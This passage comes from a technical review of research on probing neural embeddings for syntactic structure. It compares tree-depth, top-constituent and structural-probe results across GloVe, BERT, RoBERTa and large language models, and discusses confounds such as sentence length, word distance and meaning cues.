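A probe that has found the structure of a sentence should make the same prediction when a synonym with the same grammatical role replaces a word. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, tested this on word representations from GloVe and Word2Vec, which give each word one fixed vector, and from BERT and RoBERTa, which adjust the vectors to the context. The sentences and their dependency trees came from six English corpora.

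They gave a probe with roughly ten million parameters the vectors of all the words, rather than pooling them into a sentence embedding. They generated several variants of each sentence with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and used a parser to select variants whose tree stayed close to the original. For each sentence, they recorded the worst drop in the probe's performance. One successful variant changed "windpipe cell" to "trachea cubicle" without changing the tree.

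Replacing at most two words lowered accuracy on tree depth by 26 to 35 percentage points. The drop was 27 points for GloVe and 35 for the last layer of BERT, so contextual vectors were no more robust. The standard deviations across corpora were 20 points or more.

The rank correlation between true and predicted depth, however, fell by less than 0.03. The probe still ranked deep sentences above shallow ones but often missed the exact depth. La Malfa and colleagues distrust rank correlation as a measure of robustness because in their main task, reconstructing the whole tree, it can stay high when the tree has clearly changed. For depth, though, the ranking of sentences is meaningful in itself, and accuracy alone overstates the damage.

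Some of the drop is probably due to bad substitutions. WordNet lists synonyms without regard to context, and in one sentence the verb "work" was replaced with the noun "oeuvre", which changes the grammar. La Malfa and colleagues found that such disruption was small on average, but choosing the worst variant of each sentence favours the cases where it occurred. The large probe may also have overfitted to particular words. Still, swapping in a synonym changes only one of a sentence's GloVe vectors, and that often changed the predicted depth. So the probe had learned a good deal about which words occur in deep sentences, in addition to whatever it learned about structure.

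### Separating structure from length by scoring

Conneau and colleagues dealt with length by choosing their sentences carefully. Another way is to keep natural sentences and remove the effect of length from the score. Li, Wu and Cui (2026) did this in *Verifiable but Not Predictable* for the number of propositions in a sentence. A proposition is a minimal unit of meaning, roughly a single statement. Three short clauses joined by "and" make three propositions but a shallow tree, so the number of propositions is not the same as tree depth. But both reflect how a sentence is built, and both grow with its length.

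One study used 6,093 Wikipedia sentences that human annotators had divided into propositions, and trained a linear probe to estimate the number of propositions from a sentence embedding. It tested three encoders: MiniLM, a small model from 2021, and two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding from 2025. Counting the tokens in each sentence gave a rank correlation of 0.810 with the human counts. The probes reached 0.827, 0.768 and 0.789, so two of the three did worse than counting tokens.

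Li and colleagues used two further measures to test whether the probes had learned anything beyond length. For the partial correlation, they predicted both the human number and the probe's estimate from the token count, then correlated the residuals. This gave 0.49 for MiniLM, 0.40 and 0.46 for the Qwen models, and about zero for the token count. The second measure used 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions. The probes ordered 67% to 71% of the pairs correctly, against 50% by chance. This is the cleaner test because length cannot help to order these pairs.

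Two older rule-based counters did badly on the same pairs. One estimates propositions from parts of speech and ordered 42% of the pairs correctly. The other counts words that express events and ordered 48% correctly. Both had looked useful before the control for length.

The probes also consistently underestimated the number of propositions in the longest tenth of the sentences (48 to 98 tokens), by 1.5 to 2.3 on average. The SentEval sentences have at most 28 words, so the tree-depth task would not reveal this kind of failure.

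An abandoned pilot study by Li and colleagues shows how easily such experiments go wrong. Before probing the embeddings of 48 sentences, they rescaled them using statistics from the sentences they tested on. Because there were far fewer sentences than dimensions, this let the regression reproduce the label of each held-out sentence. The modern encoder appeared far better than the 2021 one, with partial correlations of 0.58 and 0.14, but its advantage disappeared on separate training and test data.

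Both ways of controlling for length have drawbacks. Careful sampling produces more long shallow sentences and short deep ones than people normally write. Controlling for length during scoring keeps the natural mix, but a probe trained on that mix may rely on length and make little use of weaker signs of structure. Its score would then underestimate what the embedding contains.

### Structural probes and the distance between words

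The tree-depth task reduces a tree to one number. Structural probes try to recover the tree itself, using a vector for each word instead of one for the sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix *B* such that, for any two words *u* and *v* with vectors *h*ᵤ and *h*ᵥ,

‖*B*(*h*ᵤ − *h*ᵥ)‖² ≈ the number of links between *u* and *v* in the dependency tree.

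In the sentence about leading actors, "starred" and "actors" should be at a squared distance of 1, "starred" and "many" at 2, and "has" and "many" at 3. The shortest set of links that connects all the words is then the predicted tree. Hewitt and Manning also looked for a matrix under which ‖*Bh*‖² gives the depth of each word, and the largest of these depths would be the depth of the tree. They found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, but not for their baselines.

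A probe could instead succeed here by using the distance between words in the sentence. Words linked in an English dependency tree are often neighbours, so a method that links every word to the next one gets many links right without any syntax. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested how much structural probes depend on word distance. They trained probes on word vectors from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, and measured how often a probe recovered each link in the tree.

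Accuracy fell as the distance between linked words increased and as the link got deeper in the tree. At a depth of 10, a trained probe did no better than the raw distances between the vectors. The predictability of the words made little difference. The probes still performed far better than a baseline that uses only the distance between words, so proximity can't explain all of their success.

In natural text, depth and distance vary together, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 artificial sentences to separate them. Adding adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", increases the distance between them but not the depth. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

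In sentences like "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", each subject stays next to its verb as the nesting grows. Accuracy fell with depth here too, although it was lowest in the middle of the sentence. The distance between a subject and its verb had a stronger effect than depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest pair, "fox" and "protects", was the easiest to recover because its words are adjacent.

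A single prepositional phrase could cause the probes to make errors. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", they often linked "moves" to "cat", the nearest noun, instead of "mouse". Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that one cause is the training data, in which most links join neighbouring words. Another possible cause is that the language models don't represent the structure accurately.

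Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured accuracy separately for 42 grammatical relations, such as subject, object and adjectival modifier, in newspaper text. Three properties of a relation explained about 74% of the differences in BERT's scores:

- the average distance between the two words, on a logarithmic scale, with longer distances lowering accuracy;
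- the spread of those distances, with a wider spread raising accuracy when the average stays the same, because more of the links are then short;
- the diversity of the words that serve as heads, with greater diversity lowering accuracy.

The same pattern held in four other models, from GPT-2 to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The effect of diversity suggests that the models represent a relation such as "object of" partly through the particular words it connects.

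Distance between words is harder to control for than sentence length, because sentences of equal length can differ in structure, but some relations are long-distance by nature. Vigneaux and colleagues found that one of the worst-recovered relations was the link between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Such clauses are also an important source of deep trees, so structural probes are weakest on some of the links that most affect tree depth.

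## Top constituents: what are the main parts of the sentence?

In the top-constituents task, a probe predicts which phrases stand directly below the sentence node of the constituency tree, in order. Conneau and colleagues give the example "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared." Its main parts are an adverb phrase ("Then"), a noun phrase, a verb phrase ("appeared") and the full stop, so the label is "ADVP NP VP ."

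The task has 20 classes of equal size, one for each of the 19 most common sequences and one for all other sequences, so the majority score is 5.0%. The Hugging Face copy of the data lists the labels, and the table shows ten of them with invented examples. The final "." in a label also stands for question marks and exclamation marks.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| NP VP . | She left. |
| ADVP NP VP . | Then she left. |
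| CC NP VP . | But she left. |
| PP NP VP . | In the morning she left. |
| SBAR NP VP . | When he called she left. |
| S CC S . | He called and she left. |
| VP . | Leave the room. |
| VBD NP VP . | Did she leave? |
| WHNP SQ . | What did she see? |
| WHADVP SQ . | Where did she go? |

CC is a coordinating conjunction, SBAR is a subordinate clause, and VBD is a past-tense verb. WHNP and WHADVP are phrases built around a question word, and SQ is the rest of the question. Ten of the 19 named classes are "NP VP ." with something added in front.

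Shi, Padhi and Knight introduced the task in 2016 to test whether a translation system trained on strings of words without parses learns the grammar of its source language. Conneau and colleagues kept the 20 classes but doubt that the earlier study controlled for sentence length and for words shared between the training and test sentences.

### The 2018 scores

Sentence length alone gave 9.3% accuracy. Naive Bayes reached 41.9% using single words and 53.0% when it also counted pairs of adjacent words. The bag of vectors reached 68.1%, and the human bound was 84.0%. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the trained and untrained encoders.

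| Training objective | BiLSTM, last state | BiLSTM, max pooling | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 76.3 | 71.8 | 47.5 |
| Language inference | 70.5 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Translation into French | 81.6 | 81.9 | 77.6 |
| Translation into German | 81.8 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Translation into Finnish | 81.3 | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| Predicting the next sentence | 75.4 | 72.5 | 79.2 |
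| Reproducing the input (autoencoder) | 78.2 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| Writing the parse tree | 89.4 | 89.6 | 88.9 |

On word content and tree depth, the untrained BiLSTM did much better with max pooling than with the last state. On top constituents, it did better with the last state, 76.3% to 71.8%. This is probably because half of a bidirectional network reads the sentence backwards and finishes on its opening words, where most of the classes differ. Conneau and colleagues did not test this explanation.

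Translation training added only about 5 points to that untrained score, and training on language inference lowered it by 6. Translation training added 30 points or more to the convolutional network's score, but the untrained version had scored below Naive Bayes with word pairs. The encoders trained on translation reach about 82% almost regardless of architecture, so the benefit of training depends on how good the random network already was, as in the tree-depth task.

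### Words that give the structure away

The bag of vectors classifies two thirds of these sentences correctly, even though it ignores word order. Conneau and colleagues explain this using the example of the "WHNP SQ ." class. A sentence in this class, such as "How long before you leave us again?", must contain a question word and often contains an auxiliary or modal verb. Those words affect the average, so the probe can guess the class from it.

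The two question-word classes make up only a tenth of the test sentences, so they cannot account for 68.1% by themselves. But the words in a sentence can hint at other classes too. "VBD NP VP ." requires a verb like "did" or "was", and three classes require a coordinating conjunction. Commands usually have no subject, so they may lack pronouns.

These cues are unreliable. "She knew what he wanted." has a question word but is an ordinary "NP VP ." sentence. "She was leaving." and "Was she leaving?" contain the same words but belong to different classes, so a plain average of their word vectors can separate them only by the punctuation mark. Adjacent word pairs like "was she" are more informative, which would explain why word pairs raised the Naive Bayes score by 11 points on this task. They raised it by half a point on tree depth.

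The translation encoders scored about 14 points higher than the bag of vectors. That margin does not require a full parse, since an encoder could gain a lot just by encoding which word came first.

### Learning the parser's mistakes

The encoder trained to write out parse trees scored highest, at 89.6%, which is above the human bound. If 16% of the parser's labels are wrong, an encoder that captured English grammar perfectly would score only about 84%.

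At least 5.6 points of the encoder's 89.6% must then come from sentences that the parser labelled wrongly, which is about a third of the parser's errors. The bound has a margin of error of roughly five points, so chance could almost explain this one result. But the encoder also exceeded the bound on tense, subject number and object number, by 6 to 9 points, which makes chance a poor explanation. Conneau and colleagues conclude that the encoder learned to mimic the parser that produced its training trees.

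The list of classes suggests how this might work. It contains both "RB NP VP ." and "ADVP NP VP .", where RB is the tag for a single adverb. So the parser sometimes puts an opening adverb in its own phrase and sometimes attaches it directly to the sentence node. If the parser chooses between the two in a regular way that a linguist would reject, an encoder trained on thousands of its trees can learn that pattern.

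An encoder that has never seen a parse can also benefit from predictable errors in the parser's labels, because the probe trains on 100,000 of those labels. On the tense task, the bag of vectors scored 89.1% against a bound of 85%. On top constituents, only the parse-tree encoders exceeded the bound, but some of the other encoders' accuracy may also come from such errors.

The human bound is the same for tree depth, so label errors can't explain why the parse-tree encoder did so much worse on that task. Part of the reason is that tree depth requires detail down to the deepest leaf. Word cues probably contribute to the difference too, since no single word shows that a tree has nine levels rather than eight.

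### A negative correlation with similarity

Conneau and colleagues found that embeddings with high top-constituents scores tended to do worse on sentiment classification of movie reviews, the STS tests and SICK-R, in which a model predicts how closely related people consider two sentences. The two number tasks showed the same pattern.

They offer two explanations for the correlation. It might expose a bias in the applications. SICK-R deliberately includes pairs of active and passive sentences with the same meaning, and an embedding that keeps the structure would place them too far apart. Or the correlation might reflect how people judge similarity. Most people find two sentences very similar if they differ only in whether the object is singular or plural, so an embedding that marks this difference strongly will place them further apart than people would.

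The active–passive example fits this task less well than it seems to, because "The cat chased the mouse." and "The mouse was chased by the cat." both have the label "NP VP .". The passive changes the structure inside the verb phrase, not the top of the tree. The number example is about a different probing task.

The choice of encoders may matter more than either reading. The parse-tree encoders had the best top-constituents scores but very low STS Benchmark scores (30.8 to 44.8), while the inference-trained BiLSTMs were near the bottom on top constituents and had the best STS scores (74.2 and 76.6). This doesn't show that storing syntax harms an embedding, because the parse-tree encoders had also lost most of the words. Still, the idea that an embedding of meaning should contain little syntax caught on, and researchers who try to separate meaning from syntax use the top-constituents task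 to measure how much syntax remains.

### Does a syntax probe detect syntax or meaning?

Any probe for grammar might rely on word cues. In "The dog chased the ball across the garden", a probe could link "dog" to "chased" because dogs often chase things, without any information about subjects and verbs. Linguists separate grammar from meaning with sentences like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. A probe that uses only syntax should do as well on such sentences as on normal ones.

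Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with invented words. In the test sentences of an English dependency treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing. The pseudowords had regular endings, so each could stand in for a word of the same grammatical form. The resulting "Jabberwocky sentences", named after Lewis Carroll's poem, have the same dependency trees as the originals.

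They trained two kinds of probe on the ordinary sentences, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and a perceptron probe, using word vectors from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Both probes predict distances between words, but the perceptron probe is trained directly to recover the correct tree. On Jabberwocky sentences, the share of links that the perceptron probe recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. All three models still beat the baselines, and BERT beat a baseline of fastText vectors joined to word-position information by 20.4 points.

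For the structural probe, Maudslay and Cotterell measured the rank correlation between true and predicted distances and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 scored by a rule that links each word to the next one.

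Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning as a cue. They make no claim about whether BERT encodes syntax, because the weakness may lie in the probes. A fairer test would also train the probe on Jabberwocky sentences, but they had too few pseudowords. They also argue that even a perfect score would show little, because both probes ignore the direction and type of each link. A five-word sentence has only 5³ = 125 possible trees without directions or types. Adding a direction and one of 36 types to each link raises that to 5 · 125 · 36⁴, or just over a billion.

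Language models split unfamiliar words into pieces, and Maudslay and Cotterell used only the vector of the first piece. This may also have made the drop larger, because the first piece of a long invented word may lack the ending that marks the word as a verb or a plural.

#### Real words in the wrong places

Pseudowords have no meaning, and a language model has probably never seen them. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, avoided the second problem by using real words. They replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text, with words that occur elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to their head and the same kinds of dependents. For example, a sentence about the chairman of a Dutch publishing group became "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls,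 a Dutch snaking group."

This study probed constituency trees, so it is closer to the top-constituents task. In one test, a linear probe received the vectors of two words and predicted the label of the smallest phrase that contains both. In the Dikoya sentence, the answer for "a" and "village" is NP, and the answer for "Dikoya" and "village" is S because they are in different main parts of the sentence. In another test, the probe predicted whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase, or forms one by itself. Three more linear classifiers together rebuilt the whole tree. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, in percent.

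| Test | Original text | Trained on text with two thirds replaced, tested on original text | Trained and tested on text with two thirds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shared phrase | 84.4 | 78.6 | 73.7 |
| Position in phrase | 95.9 | 93.6 | 90.2 |
| Position and type of phrase | 90.7 | 85.3 | 81.5 |
| Whole tree (F1) | 82.6 | 78.3 | 72.8 |
| Whole tree (F1), BERT with random weights | 51.4 | 48.0 | 44.7 |

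F1 is a score that falls both when a probe predicts wrong phrases and when it misses real ones. RoBERTa lost about 10 points on whole trees, but the network with random weights lost nearly 7, so the gap between them narrowed only from 31 points to 28. Most of the benefit of pretraining therefore remained after the text lost its meaning. In the middle column, a probe trained on largely nonsensical text still recovered most of the structure of normal text.

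Arps and colleagues say the remaining drop may occur because the probes still use meaning even after training on corrupted text, or because some of the corrupted sentences are ungrammatical, as the "s" in the example suggests. The study did not include a probe trained on normal text and tested on nonsense, so its smaller drop is not directly comparable with the 15.4-point drop for pseudowords.

They also ranked the model's neurons by their importance to the probe and found that only 21% of the top tenth were the same for the original and the heavily corrupted text. They take this as a sign that different neurons carry syntax and meaning. But the two corrupted versions shared only 27% of their top tenth with each other, so the ranking may be unstable.

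The test of the smallest shared phrase also suggests that the broad parts of a sentence are easier to recover than the details. Among the most common labels, the RoBERTa probe was right for about 92% of the word pairs that meet at S, compared with 85% for noun phrases and 83% for verb phrases. Words that are far apart usually meet at S, which makes those pairs easier to guess.

#### Nonsense that is grammatical

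In a follow-up, *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues addressed the problem of ungrammatical sentences by replacing only content words and adding rules for each language, such as changing "an" to "a" when the next word requires it. They covered Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. In a small check, annotators rated 78% of the English sentences as grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method that matched only word class and inflection.

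The probe in this study predicts directed, labelled dependency trees, which meets one of Maudslay and Cotterell's objections. It was trained only on normal text, and its score is the share of words for which it found both the head and the type of relation. With mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, the English score fell from 67.9% on normal text to 63.8% on nonsense. Across the five languages, the drop ranged from 3.1 points in Russian to 8.3 in Arabic. With mGPT, which reads text only from left to right, the drop ranged from 6.0 to 13.5 points.

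The probe lost more accuracy in finding the head than in naming the relation. Arps and colleagues think mGPT's accuracy drops more because its vector for a word cannot reflect later words, which may include the head. When they chose replacements without regard to grammatical relations, the probes did worse, so ungrammatical test sentences probably explain part of the larger drops in earlier studies.

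Diego-Simón and colleagues found that their probes did about as well on unpredictable words as on predictable ones, and infer that probes should work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested links. That goes further than the evidence, because an unpredictable word in ordinary text, unlike a pseudoword, is still a familiar word with a known part of speech.

None of these experiments used the top-constituents task, and replacing content words would remove only some of its confounds. "What did the blick glorp?" is nonsense, but "what" and "did" still reveal the class. The experiments also tested vectors for individual words. When Arps and colleagues averaged the two word vectors in their 2022 study instead of joining them end to end, accuracy on the smallest phrase containing both words fell from 84.4% to 63.9%. A sentence embedding made by average pooling combines many more than two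 vectors.

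## The three tasks on transformer models, layer by layer

The 2018 encoders each produced one vector per sentence. A transformer gives each token its own vector and updates it at every layer, using attention to draw on the other tokens. With 12 layers, a ten-token sentence yields 120 vectors. To probe the model, researchers must therefore choose a layer and a rule for pooling its token vectors into one, and either choice can change a score by tens of percentage points.

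### BERT in 2019

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained the SentEval probes on each of the 12 layers of BERT. As the sentence embedding, they used the vector of the marker token that BERT places before the first word of every input, rather than an average over the tokens. Before the first layer, the marker has the same vector in every sentence, so anything a probe finds in it after that must have come through attention to the words. They also probed a copy of BERT with random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

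| Layer | Word content | Tree depth | Tree depth, random weights | Top constituents | Top constituents, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9 | 35.9 | 29.8 | 63.6 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 40.6 | 29.3 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| 3 | 66.5 | 39.7 | 29.3 | 71.5 | 53.0 |
| 4 | 69.8 | 39.4 | 28.6 | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 69.2 | 40.6 | 28.8 | 81.3 | 50.5 |
| 6 | 63.5 | 41.3 | 28.3 | 83.3 | 46.7 |
| 7 | 56.9 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 84.1 | 44.6 |
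| 8 | 51.1 | 39.2 | 28.9 | 84.0 | 44.5 |
| 9 | 47.9 | 38.5 | 27.7 | 83.1 | 43.3 |
| 10 | 43.4 | 38.1 | 28.2 | 81.7 | 41.9 |
| 11 | 42.8 | 36.3 | 28.4 | 80.3 | 41.2 |
| 12 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 27.8 | 76.5 | 39.3 |

Word-content accuracy peaks at layer 4. Top-constituent accuracy rises by ten points between layers 4 and 5 and peaks at layer 7, at about the human bound of 84%. Tree-depth accuracy stays between 38% and 41% from layer 2 to layer 10, with no clear peak.

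Two of these results are poor by the standards of 2018. BERT's best tree-depth score is only four points above the bag of vectors and five points below an untrained BiLSTM with max pooling. Its best word-content score is 22 points below the bag of vectors. BERT did beat the published results on bigram shift and coordination inversion, both of which depend on word order.

On word content, the randomly initialised BERT never scored above 0.5%, whereas the untrained BiLSTM had reached 88.8%. The BiLSTM used pretrained fastText vectors, but the random BERT's word vectors were random too. BERT's gain over random weights therefore includes everything it learned about individual words, so it can't be compared with the gains from 2018.

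The scores reported by Jawahar and colleagues only loosely fit their conclusion, often repeated in later papers, that BERT holds surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Subject number, classed as a semantic task, peaks at layer 6, before bigram shift, a syntactic task that peaks at layer 9. Tense, another semantic task, stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to the top. The evidence for semantics at the top comes mainly from odd man out, which peaks at layer 12, and coordination inversion, which peaks at layer 9.

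The clearest trend is that the upper layers lose surface information. A probe could read sentence length from layer 3 with 96.2% accuracy, but from layer 12 with only 69.5%, which is 21 points lower than with random weights. This loss may also explain why tree-depth accuracy falls in the upper layers, because a probe can combine length with other cues to predict depth.

The same study also clustered vectors for short phrases and checked how well the clusters matched phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. The match was best in the lowest layers, with a score of 0.38 at layer 1 and 0.19 at layer 12. In a second test, a probe predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural when nouns of the opposite number stand between it and its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". With one such noun, accuracy rose from 40.4% at layer 1 to 75.7% at layer 8. So in BERT,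 short phrases are easiest to recover near the input, while syntactic relations across a longer stretch of the sentence need more layers.

### RoBERTa and the choice of pooling

In *MoLEx*, Teo and Nguyen (2025) repeated the experiment on RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but a different training procedure. Their paper is about a fine-tuning method that mixes the layers of a pretrained model, and they wanted to know what information each layer could provide. The table counts the layers from 1, as for BERT.

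| Layer | Word content | Tree depth | Top constituents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 32.0 | 48.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 31.1 | 54.1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 31.8 | 57.6 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 31.8 | 59.9 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 29.0 | 48.4 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 30.7 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 29.8 | 50.0 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 27.0 | 43.7 |
| 12 | 18.3 | 30.6 | 60.3 |

RoBERTa scores far lower than BERT here, and on word content it is close to guessing in most layers. But it still retains information about the words. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher averaged RoBERTa's token vectors and got 62.6% on word content, 42.9% on tree depth and 75.0% on top constituents.

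BERT's scores also depend on pooling, though less than RoBERTa's. On word content, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher report 50% for BERT's marker token and 61% for the average. Jawahar and colleagues found nearly the same score for the marker token at layer 12, 49.1%. BERT leads RoBERTa by about 30 points on this task when the marker token is used, but the two are level when averages are used.

A likely reason is that BERT was trained to judge, from the marker token, whether one sentence follows another. RoBERTa's developers dropped that task, so nothing in its training pushed the corresponding token to summarise the sentence. An average over tokens doesn't depend on any one token containing that summary.

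Some of RoBERTa's low scores may also come from probes that failed to train. On coordination inversion, a task with two equally common answers, layers 2 to 4 scored 50.00%, the score a probe gets by giving every sentence the same answer. On top constituents, the score rises by 25 points from layer 4 to layer 5. A probe stuck on one answer is a simpler explanation for this jump than attention bringing lost information back from other tokens, though that is possible in principle.

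### Large language models and the choice of layer

OPT and Pythia, like most large language models, process text from left to right, so each token's vector reflects only that token and the ones before it. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* therefore uses the last token's vector, the only one that reflects the whole sentence. The study covers six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It includes the word-content task but not tree depth or top constituent, and it also includes sentence length, bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion.

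The linear probes did progressively worse on the two surface tasks, word content and sentence length, from the lower layers to the upper ones. Their performance on the other three tasks peaked in the middle, close to the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the vectors at a layer vary. The researchers treat intrinsic dimension as a measure of how rich the features are. The peak came at layer 15 of 24 in the mid-sized OPT model and layer 13 of 32 in the largest Pythia model.

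The final layer, by contrast, was always best for predicting the next token. The researchers infer that a language model builds a description of its input in the first phase and converts it into a prediction in the second. If that is right, the last token's vector from the final layer is a poor sentence embedding, because it is the one most specialised for predicting the next token.

Averaging the token vectors avoids relying on the last token, but the vectors for early tokens are computed without the rest of the sentence. With averaged Llama vectors, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher found 55.6% on word content, 39.9% on tree depth and 82.2% on top constituents. The top-constituents score is 7 points higher than with averaged RoBERTa vectors, while the other two are lower.

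The best layer differs on other tests. Rizwan and colleagues found that on classification, retrieval and similarity benchmarks, the best layer was usually among the last few but not always the final one. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained probes on word vectors to find each word's head in the dependency tree, and for most models the best layer was in the first half. No single layer is best for every property, so comparing two models at a fixed layer can favour one by accident.

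*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* reports results on the tree-depth and top-constituent tasks in English, French and Chinese, but only for the final layer, with averaged tokens. The models are Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, each in two sizes. The researchers explain how they recomputed the sentence-length labels after translation, but they don't name the parser that produced the new trees, and tree depth depends on the parser's grammar.

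They tested how removing a small set of weights affects a model. They fine-tuned each model on novels in the three languages and scored each weight by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients during training. They then added up the scores for the three languages and set the top 1% of weights in each part of each layer to zero. Accuracy fell on every task in all three languages, most on top constituents and coordination inversion.

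This shows that the probing scores depend on weights that matter in all three languages, but not that those weights handle syntax in particular, because the models were no longer functioning. The perplexity of the smaller Qwen model, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Nearly any property would be harder to read from such a model.

### What training for similarity does to the scores

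Most sentence embeddings in practical use come from transformers trained further to capture similarity in meaning. Tsukagoshi, Sasano and Takeda (2022), in *Comparison and Combination of Sentence Embeddings Derived from Different Supervision Signals*, measured what the embeddings lose in this training. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, each in two sizes, with two fine-tuned versions of the same models: Sentence-BERT (SBERT), trained on natural language inference, and DefSent, trained to predict a word from its dictionary definition. All the embeddings were averages of token vectors, so pooling could not explain the differences.

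On the SentEval probing tasks, the models without fine-tuning scored highest on average, followed by DefSent and then SBERT. DefSent matched the models without fine-tuning on word content, tense and subject number, which makes sense because predicting a word from its definition requires attending to the definition's individual words.

The models ranked differently on similarity. For the smaller BERT, the average rank correlation with human ratings over seven datasets was 0.53 without fine-tuning, 0.73 for SBERT and 0.75 for DefSent. The original BERT scored lower because its embeddings of almost all sentences point in a similar direction, with an average cosine of 0.82 between the sentences of a pair. For example, people rated the similarity of "A man is playing a guitar" and "A woman is cutting vegetable" 0 out of 5, but their cosine similarity was 0.89 in the original BERT, compared with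 0.29 in SBERT. A probe can still pick up the small differences between the original model's embeddings.

The loss is uneven across the three tasks. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher report results for SimCSE, a version of RoBERTa trained on language inference pairs. Its word-content score is close to that of averaged RoBERTa (60.8% against 62.6%), but tree depth falls from 42.9% to 28.9% and top constituents from 75.0% to 56.7%. A recent SBERT model shows the same pattern, with 66.2% on word content, 29.9% on tree depth and 63.0% on top constituents. Both models score lower on the two syntactic tasks than an average of GloVe vectors, which contains no information about word order. SimCSE normally uses the first token rather than the average, so some of its drop may come from the pooling method.

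Training a model for similarity should lead it to discard information about top constituents. "He read the book because he was interested in history" has a noun phrase and a verb phrase directly below S. Moving the "because" clause to the front adds a subordinate clause at that level but doesn't change the meaning. The model ought to keep information about who did what to whom, since that does affect meaning.

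Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?*, had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from six existing datasets and then rate how similar the resulting pairs were in meaning. Some rewrites change only the form, such as by turning an active sentence into a passive one. Others rearrange the concepts, so that "Tom likes Taylor Swift" becomes "Taylor Swift likes Tom". Twelve models from five families, including SBERT, SimCSE and an OpenAI embedding model, did badly on both. Averaged over the datasets, the rank correlation between a model's similarities and ChatGPT's ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.23 for changes of form and from 0.20 to 0.42 for rearranged concepts.

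All of these models do well on the datasets the sentences came from. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues retrained SBERT on text with shuffled words or swapped concepts, and it still did well on ordinary similarity tests. Models score well on those tests mostly by recognising shared content words, and ignoring how the words fit together rarely lowers their scores.

The low correlations for changes of form call for some caution. If most rewrites keep the meaning, the correct ratings will all be high, and small errors in the ratings can lower a rank correlation even for a good model. Some of the rewrites are also odd English, such as "Won the championship has the team." The researchers checked 800 pairs by hand and had to correct at most 3% in any group. They also found a correlation of 0.84 between ChatGPT's ratings and people's on an ordinary similarity dataset, but its ratings may be less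 accurate on sentences designed to be difficult.

### Building a sentence vector along the parse tree

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's 2026 model uses syntax explicitly, rather than relying on a transformer's vectors to contain it. It parses the sentence and combines the word vectors in the order set by the parse tree. For "a sentence is parsed", it first combines "a" with "sentence" and "is" with "parsed", then combines the two phrases.

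Each node of the tree has two vectors, a syntactic one *X* with 64 dimensions and a semantic one *E* with 1,024. For a parent *p* with a left child *l* and a right child *r*,

*X*ₚ = ⊕(*X*ₗ, *X*ᵣ)

*E*ₚ = ⊗(*E*ₗ, *E*ᵣ; *X*ₚ).

Both ⊕ and ⊗ are small recurrent networks adapted to trees. The parent's syntactic vector helps set the parameters of ⊗, so the model can combine the parts of a noun phrase differently from those of a verb phrase. At the leaves, the semantic vectors come from GloVe, RoBERTa or Llama, and the syntactic vectors are learned from the word's category. The sentence embedding is the top node's two vectors joined end to end.

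The model trains on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, using six tasks that need no human labels. From a node's syntactic vector, it predicts the node's category, its sibling's category and whether the node is a left or right child. From the semantic vector, it again predicts whether the node is a left or right child, and it generates the text of the node and of its sibling.

The table compares the resulting embeddings with plain averages of the same word vectors, in percent.

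| Word vectors | Word content, average | Word content, composed | Tree depth, average | Tree depth, composed | Top constituents, average | Top constituents, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
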